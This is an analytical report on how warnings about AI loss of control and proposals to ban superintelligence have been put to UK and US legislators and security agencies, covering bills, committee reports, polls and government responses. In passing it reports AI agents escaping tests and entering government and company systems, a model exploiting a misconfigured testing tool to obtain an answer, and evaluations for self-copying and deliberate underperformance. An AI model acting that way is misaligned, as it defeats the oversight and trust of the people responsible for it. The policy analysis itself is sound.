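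The Warnock rule, which bars research on human embryos after 14 days, is a useful precedent because it set a limit well before anyone could reach it. But nobody knows how to measure how close a model is to superintelligence, whereas scientists can count the days an embryo has developed. The rule was also useful even if only Britain enforced it, because embryo experiments abroad would not endanger people in Britain as a superintelligence built abroad could.

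### The superintelligence bill in Parliament

In early 2026 the government still treated superintelligence as a remote question. It told Lord Hunt on 26 January that both the definition of superintelligence and whether it could be achieved were matters of debate, according to the summary in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later Leong told peers that Britain was working with the G7, the G20, the United Nations and others to build a shared understanding of the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

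The government's tone changed after the summer's incidents. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament that agents had gone beyond what their operators intended and that each had decided on its own how to carry out its task. He said that people's ability to understand, secure and control such systems would have to advance along with their capabilities. The incidents probably did more to change the tone than ControlAI's campaign did, since ControlAI had already been making its case for well over a year.

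Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill was unlikely to pass. The government had already made clear that it would not support it, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

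On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change course by supporting the bill and using Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once headed the civil service, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

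This letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's original statement, because it endorses a bill that would impose one. At most about three-quarters of the statement's Westminster supporters went on to sign the letter, and the true share is probably lower, since some people may have signed only the letter. Even so, many politicians were evidently willing to move from general concern to supporting a specific and severe measure once the incidents had given them a reason.

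The government did not reject all new rules. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, Narayan (2026) said it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

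Parliament listed the bill's second reading, at which MPs debate a bill's general principles, for 13 November, but that debate appears not to have happened. Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Lake planned to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems. The phrase "runaway machine intelligence" describes the loss of control directly, so he could avoid arguing about how intelligent a machine must be to count as superintelligent.

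### The select committee's report

Byrne's committee has had more visible influence on the government than the bill. The committee scrutinises the government and has 11 members from three parties, including seven from Labour. It began a long-term inquiry into AI on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Members then put that evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and afterwards questioned AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This tested the claims better than a debate would have, because in a debate each member speaks for a few minutes and witnesses can't answer.

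The committee published the inquiry's first report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's research but stresses that it is not a regulator. AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release, learn about an incident or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. Besides the missing powers to inspect models and stop dangerous activity, they include:

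- no definition of acceptable harm or of the level of risk at which the government should step in;
- no requirement for developers to provide evidence of safety before a release;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model for anyone to download;
- inadequate ways of making developers liable and compensating people they harm;
- weak protection for whistleblowers.

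The committee thinks Britain may need several approaches at once to close these gaps: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure such a convention in 2027, while Britain leads the G20.

The report's summary argues that Britain will benefit fully from AI only if people trust it, and that agents which escape from tests and enter government systems damage that trust. The report cites OECD estimates suggesting that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The summary does not mention superintelligence or extinction. A minister can accept its argument while doubting most of the campaigners' premises, because it treats safety as a condition for growth instead of a competing aim.

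That probably helped the report's reception. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Byrne wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles. Byrne is not a neutral judge of his own committee's influence, and AISI had also written to Burnham the day before. But on the evidence so far, the government has been more receptive to the measures in the committee's report than to a ban.

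### Hearings in Congress

American legislators first heard the case mainly from the people building the technology. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out a sentence Altman had written in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, then told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

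Altman proposed a licensing agency at that hearing. Two years later, on 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". His change of position shows that a case for regulation is weak if it relies on executives' support, which they can withdraw. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in September 2023, but their 2025 bill centres on a federal testing programme instead.

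By June 2025 members of Congress were asking about superintelligence, but mostly as part of the rivalry with China. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that month subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Jack Clark of Anthropic said he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Mark Beall of AI Policy Network distinguished the commercial and military contest with China from a race to superintelligence, which he warned could lead to a loss of control. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took up his warning and asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI that would then act independently. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require that artificial general intelligence be aligned with human values.

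As the hearing's subtitle suggests, a member could accept these warnings and still want America to race. Beall tried to prevent this by distinguishing between the two contests, but the distinction works only if members believe that nobody would control the winning system.

ControlAI has taken its British method to North America. According to lgonza, its US staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees, met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Canada, a single employee met 100 lawmakers in the same time, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. American offices have far more staff than British ones, so a meeting with a congressional aide may be less likely to produce a public commitment from the member.

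After agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, members of Congress asked for hearings in an August letter. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, five days before Sobel introduced his. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked both bills to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* linked the American bill to worries about rogue agents.

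Neither Sanders nor Casar is a Republican, but the narrower American bills have sponsors from both parties: Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on shutdown powers, and Hawley and Blumenthal on testing. This suggests that concern about losing control crosses party lines more easily than support for a ban does, though a few pairs of sponsors are limited evidence. All these bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027, when the newly elected Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

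### What legislators repeated

Warnings often changed as legislators passed them on. The table compares some of their statements with the likely originals.

| Original claim | What the legislator said | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25% | Lord Fairfax: Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25% | Stronger |
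| In 2024 OpenAI reported that a model had used a badly configured testing tool to obtain the answer to a hacking exercise | Iqbal Mohamed: an AI got around its containment through a back door it had created | Stronger |
| ControlAI says that AI is "grown, not built", so its developers do not fully understand it | Baroness Foster, an unaffiliated peer: no one, including the developers, understands it | Stronger |
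| ControlAI says that no method exists to control superintelligence | Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer: no technical solution is in sight | About the same |
| Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Blumenthal: Altman may have meant the effect on jobs | Weaker |

The OpenAI case best fits Mohamed's description, though he did not name the model. That model found an unexpected route to its goal, which is a real concern, but it did not create its own means of escape.

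Most of these changes are small, and speeches leave little room for definitions. They still matter, because legislators can cite each other's errors as evidence. Fairfax's version of Amodei's estimate changes a forecast about civilisation, where the disaster might be recoverable, into one about extinction, where it could not be. No other peer corrected him. Advocates who brief politicians could prevent some of these errors by giving them one sentence per estimate, stating the outcome, the period and any conditions.

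Peers often cited experts' warnings and the lack of a solution to the control problem, but spent much less time on whether a ban would work or what it would cost, the weakest parts of the campaigners' case. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, was an exception. He said that some countries and organisations have stronger incentives to hurry than to be careful. He also argued that regulation would always lag behind the technology without an internationally accepted definition of artificial general intelligence.

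### What the public says it wants

Advocates on both sides of the Atlantic tell legislators that the public supports their position. Polls show widespread concern, but the level of support depends heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, United States, published April 2025 | Whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 51% more concerned |
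| Gallup, United States, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, January 2025 | A law requiring developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them | 87% in favour |
| The same poll | A ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, United States, autumn 2025 | Whether superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed | 64% chose one of these |

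Pew's question measures concern, not support for any policy. The 51% would include someone worried mainly about losing her job as well as someone who fears extinction. Gallup's question is more useful because it includes a drawback, slower development, which 80% accepted. But Gallup asked about safety rules in general, which could range from data protection to a ban on superintelligence.

The ControlAI poll separates support for regulation from support for a ban better than the other polls do, because the same people answered both questions. Since 87% wanted proof of safety and 60% wanted a ban, at least 27% wanted proof of safety but not a ban. ControlAI can fairly say that a majority of British adults supported a ban, but a much larger majority supported the kind of safety requirement that Byrne's committee is now considering.

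The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had proved it safe. The combined figure fits the institute's own proposal, a prohibition that can be lifted, but overstates support for the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill. The institute and ControlAI chose the questions in their own polls, and neither asked whether people would still want a ban if China did not join it or if it delayed new medicines. Legislators need those answers to know whether support would survive a campaign against the bill.

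Legislators also cite polls in debates to argue for milder measures. In December 2025 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, in which 72% of people said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. She used this to ask for an AI bill that would make testing of frontier models compulsory, and argued that regulation would help the government's plans to spread AI through the economy. This is a more cautious use of the figure than citing it to support a ban, because comfort with regulated AI implies that people want to use it.

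### What legislators have done

The case has so far produced many more signatures and speeches than laws. Neither the British nor the American bill to ban superintelligence has passed. When Byrne's committee reported in November, Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, more than two years after Labour promised binding regulation.

The existing laws come from American states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.

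Legislators in both states therefore accepted part of the risk claim, that developers could lose control of a frontier model with disastrous results. They chose disclosure as the measure, which leaves developers free to keep building more capable systems.

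## How the case has been put to national security agencies

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spent most of his October 2025 lecture on terrorists and hostile states, but he also warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He said he wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. The question that opened the Lords debate in January, printed in Hansard, quotes him as calling these "potential future risks". In the speech that followed, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Lord Fairfax left out the words "potential future".

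### What changes when the danger is a security threat

Security officials have a duty to prepare for severe events that will probably never happen. British emergency planners score each danger by its likelihood and its impact in a reasonable worst case. The government's 2023 National Risk Register had a likelihood band for events with less than a 0.2% chance. A planner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% is expected to have a plan for it, even though a legislator who gives the same figure may decide to spend her time on other subjects.

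This way of scoring only partly suits the risk claim. The register's top band for deaths began at about 1,000, so human extinction would score no higher than a flood that killed a few thousand people. The scores can show a minister that a risk needs preparation, but not how much more it matters than other risks in the same band. In 2023 the register listed AI with slow-moving "chronic" risks and did not score it.

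Evidence about a security threat may also be secret, so people without access to it have to rely on summaries, which can mislead. Robin Butler, who signed September's letter supporting a British ban, led the official review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2004. The review found that the dossier the government had published before the war left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was.

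The security case also makes emergency powers thinkable. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, ministers can make temporary laws without a prior vote, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The emergency orders in ControlAI's draft bill could last six months and would need no vote. In the United States, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Such powers appeal to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because ordinary legislation may take longer.

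In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that normal politics would not allow. Wæver thinks it is usually better to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue about them. The theory is useful here because an audience can accept the threat and still refuse the extraordinary measures.

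### Fitting loss of control beside familiar threats

Officials have mostly introduced loss of control by adding it to the dangers that security agencies already handle. In a 2025 letter about the AI Security Institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote that risks might come from "malicious actors misusing AI models" and also "from the models themselves". The institute tests for both kinds of risk. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months apart, though the testers found weaknesses in every system. The institute also tests for abilities a model would need to evade control, such as copying itself to other machines or deliberately doing badly in an evaluation. It reports that some of these abilities are improving.

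The list makes an unfamiliar danger easier to assign to a department, but the comparison with a hostile state is misleading in one way. Security services usually judge a threat by an adversary's capabilities and intentions. They can infer a foreign government's intentions from its speeches, spending and intercepted messages, but nobody can reliably inspect an AI system's goals. The agents that broke out of tests in summer 2026 did harm without any apparent hostile intent, so an analyst waiting for signs of malice would have rated them harmless.

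### The American record

In late 2022 the US State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, paid a small company called Gladstone AI about $250,000 to study advanced AI. The company's report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), described two main dangers, weaponisation and loss of control. It said they could, in the worst case, threaten the human species.

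The researchers spent more than a year interviewing over 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. The interviews uncovered private worries well before employees gave similar warnings publicly in 2026. But readers couldn't check what anonymous interviewees had said, or whether the researchers had sought out the most worried people. Some company employees guessed at a 4% to 20% chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The researchers acknowledged that these guesses were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, which is hardly any evidence against a forecast of 4% and only weak evidence against one of 20%.

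Gladstone recommended making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, possibly just above the amount used for GPT-4. It also suggested considering a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models, with prison as a possible penalty. The report carried a notice that its views were not the government's. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the training limit was extremely unlikely to be adopted. He expected the government to keep to disclosure rules unless an outside shock changed its approach.

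The summer's incidents were arguably such a shock, but Congress still hasn't enacted a training limit. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who co-wrote the report, is now at AI Policy Network, whose requests to Congress are much milder than Gladstone's recommendations.

In March 2025, RAND researcher Jim Mitre testified on the subject to the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity. He and his colleague Joel Predd had identified five hard problems that AGI would create for national security, including loss of control. For each problem, the table answers the question that matters most to a defence committee. The answers in the second column are not Mitre's.

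| Problem | Would building AGI first help the United States? |
|---|---|
| AGI suddenly gives a country a decisive weapon | Yes, if the system stays under control |
| AGI shifts the balance of economic and military power | Probably |
| People without expertise learn to make weapons of mass destruction | Only if developers can keep the models away from them |
| AI systems act as independent agents that people can't control | No, and hurrying makes this more likely |
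| The race itself makes the world less stable | No |

A senator who cares most about the first two problems on Mitre's list will want to speed up, while one who cares most about the last two will want an agreement to slow down. The list doesn't rank the problems, so treating AGI as a security matter doesn't settle whether to race or show restraint.

Congress then required the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act that became law in December 2025, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Its work covers the risks, rivals' progress and how the armed forces should adopt the technology. It has no power over AI companies. Lawmakers have therefore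 accepted that AGI is plausible enough to plan for, but not that it would be impossible to control.

The White House has sent mixed signals since the summer. President Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, but his administration has supported outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreed on an incident hotline with China. The security agencies' latest public warning is about the serious problem of what attackers could do with new techniques, rather than about AI that escapes its developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

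### The British record

Des Browne, the former defence secretary, has made Britain's fullest security argument for a ban in a commentary for RUSI. He argues that superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He therefore regards it as a "threat actor" in its own right rather than an instrument, and building one would mean leaving the most powerful weapon ever made in control of itself.

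Browne also recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first nuclear test might set the atmosphere on fire, and went ahead after their calculations showed this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI scientists, he argues, have no such reassurance to offer. He is right, because physicists could calculate how fast a fireball would lose heat, whereas nobody has equations for what goals a trained system will have. But the lack of a reassuring calculation shows only that nobody can rule the danger out, not that it is likely. This is a stronger argument for inspection powers and research than for Browne's claim that a prohibition is a "sure-shot way" to keep people in control. He also wants a coalition of states, because a British prohibition would not bind a developer in California or Beijing.

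The government took up the subject seriously after the incidents of summer 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting rules applied to incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament about the incidents, including the one at the government's AI Security Institute. The statement was an official acknowledgement that loss of control had already happened, at least in a small and temporary form.

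In a letter to Liam Byrne's committee later that month, Narayan called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority". Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reports that the new administration had disbanded the technology department in July. Narayan now writes from the Cabinet Office, which also houses the National Security Secretariat. The change brings AI policy closer to the centre of government and to the officials who plan for emergencies, though peers complained that it left funding and strategy unclear.

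By autumn the emphasis was on defence. In *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Stan (2026) reports that Narayan, when asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, said the risks had grown and countries must build their defences. On 12 October the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) covers the pledges and includes a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power".

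### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, is the most direct warning about loss of control that a British government body has published. Its hedges matter as much as its warnings:

- Developers already use AI in making their next models, and the directors cite "evidence that this is accelerating development". They call it "highly uncertain" how far the process will go and whether it could eventually continue without people.
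- The directors "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They add that this has "potentially significant consequences for harm".
- "There is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.
- Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

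Self (2026), in *Burnham*, printed the last two passages, and Burnham read the others aloud to MPs. The third is the strongest because it describes the state of the evidence, which the institute is well placed to know, and makes no prediction. It supports the modest form of premise 2, that controlling much more capable systems is an unsolved problem, but not the claim that control is impossible.

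The fourth passage contains the strongest argument for acting early, which is that waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But this argument needs a limit, because otherwise the absence of evidence could justify any measure at any time. Evaluators inside the companies would help, because they could see signs of acceleration months before the public. METR's staff at Anthropic found such evidence, although Anthropic then redacted much of it.

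Some of the hedging disappeared within a day. After reading out the passage on self-improving AI, Burnham added that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript, Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows that this was his own comment, but a Reuters story, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed it to the letter. Downing Street said in its announcement that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and did not mention high uncertainty in that sentence. These changes are much less serious than those Butler found in the Iraq dossier, because the government published the letter the same afternoon and anyone could compare the versions.

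### Burnham's response

Burnham announced his policy on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons' other committees. Liam Byrne had asked him about AI systems "advancing faster than our ability to keep them safe". The transcript that Byrne published sets out four principles:

1. **Control at every level.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
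2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the companies to do so.
4. **AI for good.** Developers aim for the greatest benefit and keep their models away from "bad actors".

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, after the group's December 2026 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and told MPs that even some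 people at AI companies thought governments needed to intervene.

Alex Sobel, whose bill would ban superintelligence, was among the MPs in the room. The table compares Burnham's announcement with what Sobel's allies had asked for.

| What ban advocates wanted | What Burnham announced |
|---|---|
| Official recognition that superintelligence threatens human extinction | A warning about AI that improves itself without human direction. Downing Street's statement mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction |
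| A prohibition on developing it in Britain | No prohibition |
| A coalition of countries working towards a global ban | A G20 agreement on safety principles |
| Binding rules in place of voluntary testing | A request that companies be open, and an offer of the institute's help with evaluations |

The government accepted the advocates' diagnosis to a surprising extent, but not their remedy. Stan reports that it had already told the MPs and peers who wrote in September that a ban was not the right approach. Burnham accepted that there was a threat, then chose a cabinet committee, technical standards and diplomacy, all of which are normal politics in the terms of Buzan et al.

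Burnham's first principle could still restrict developers much more than he intended. If developers may build only systems that people can correct, and nobody knows how to correct a superintelligence, they may not build one. A country that enforced the principle strictly would have a conditional prohibition like the one the Future of Life Institute wants. But the principle has no test, deadline or penalty. The most demanding practical idea, evaluators working inside companies, appears in Burnham's spoken answer but not in Downing Street's written version, which says only that independent experts can check.

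Britain will not chair the G20 leaders' summit until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. At the doubling rate METR measured this autumn, AI time horizons would be about ten times longer by then. The G20 also works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the United States could block a compact or sign it and ignore it. The group's great advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it, whereas they did not both sign the Paris Call.

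### Attention and money

Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he became prime minister in July. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the previous spending review.

Even without the superintelligence framing, a government would probably have spent more on cyber defence after the events of November. Three days before Burnham spoke, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which took services offline as a precaution. Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

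### The wish to build it first

Critics fear that an official who hears "this technology could decide the fate of nations" will conclude that his own nation should have it. The Manhattan Project, Browne's own comparison, shows how this can happen. The Allies built the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, and they continued after learning that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost no one else did.

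Browne replies that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control. That is a good reply to an official who already believes premise 2, but an official who trusts his own country's engineers will instead hear that whoever builds it first gets a powerful weapon.

The American record mostly supports the critics. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, the House hearing where Beall testified was about why America must lead, and the Pentagon's steering committee has to consider how to adopt advanced AI as well as how to guard against its dangers. Even Mowshowitz, who supports not building superintelligence for now, wrote that some of AI's unforeseen abilities could have terrifying consequences, above all if American firms' closed models lacked "a large capabilities lead". A large lead does give defenders time to repair their systems, but this means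 that each new security danger is also a reason to stay ahead.

Britain has shown less of this tendency, probably because the companies closest to superintelligence are American-owned and Britain has more to gain from rules than from a race. But Narayan still began his September statement on escaped agents by saying that Britain must not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere".

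### Narrowing the problem to cyberattack

Security agencies already know how to count cyberattacks, find the people responsible and repair the damage, but they have no comparable routine for an AI system that its own developer can't control. The danger is that they accept the whole argument in principle but act only on the part about cyberattacks.

In 2026 the UK government used the AI Security Institute's test results in an open letter urging business leaders to prepare for attacks. The institute had found that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, having previously doubled every eight. At the new rate they would grow eightfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the old one. The same abilities would help a system escape from its developer, but the letter's readers could do little about that, and the government told them to protect their networks.

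Burnham's announcement shows the same pattern when its measures are sorted by the danger they address.

| Measure | People attacking with AI | Developers losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with reports of serious attacks due within 24 hours | Binding rules for essential services and data centres | Limits the damage an escaped agent could do |
| Reviews of the pensions attack and of every department's defences | Main purpose | Same indirect benefit |
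| £500 million in the Budget | Cyber defence and protection of public services | Some of the money for testing frontier AI |
| Four principles and the Manchester Compact | Partly, through keeping models from bad actors | Main purpose, but nothing binding yet |

The binding rules deal almost entirely with attackers, while the measures on loss of control are requests and plans. The fear of narrowing therefore fits British law and spending, but not what Burnham said.

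Advocates can reply that cyber defence is useful, because the agents that reached Hugging Face got in by hacking, and better-defended computers would be harder for any runaway system to take over. This is true of systems at today's level, but better defences would help little against a system far better at finding weaknesses than people are at repairing them, which is the case advocates worry about. Publishing how much of the £500 million goes to research on control would be a simple way to keep the effort from narrowing to cyber defence, since the announcement gives no breakdown.

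### Secrecy and scrutiny

Treating an issue as a matter of national security can also limit what the public learns about it. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that comes from or relates to MI5 and GCHQ, whichever department holds it. If the AI Security Institute works more closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, ministers could withhold more of the Institute's material under this exemption.

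There are already some signs of weak scrutiny. According to a letter of complaint published by UK Parliament in September, the institute left a committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date during a recess. The inquiry concerned AI and the workforce, so the delay looks more like the result of a busy office than a cover-up. It is still a bad sign for a body whose findings may decide whether ministers use exceptional powers.

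Companies have been responsible for more of the missing evidence. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Prime Minister acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this. A government that treats a danger as a security matter takes on secrecy, but it doesn't gain access if it still depends on the companies' goodwill to examine that danger.

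In her September letter, Onwurah also asked how the government would stop Matt Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Outsiders can't easily tell expert advice from lobbying when a small group of people moves between companies and government and much of the evidence is confidential.

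So far the security framing has not made the British debate noticeably more secret. The institute published an account of its own agents' misbehaviour in August, and Burnham released the institute's November letter within a day of receiving it. Advocates of a ban have also campaigned in public, with open letters and published drafts, because they need voters to care.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how an agent broke into a company could help the next attacker. Britain already handles this problem for its intelligence agencies through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. The committee reads classified material and publishes what it safely can. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence and asked whether the companies would accept his principles. A committee with similar access to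 unredacted evaluations could check the companies' answers without publishing details that would help attackers.
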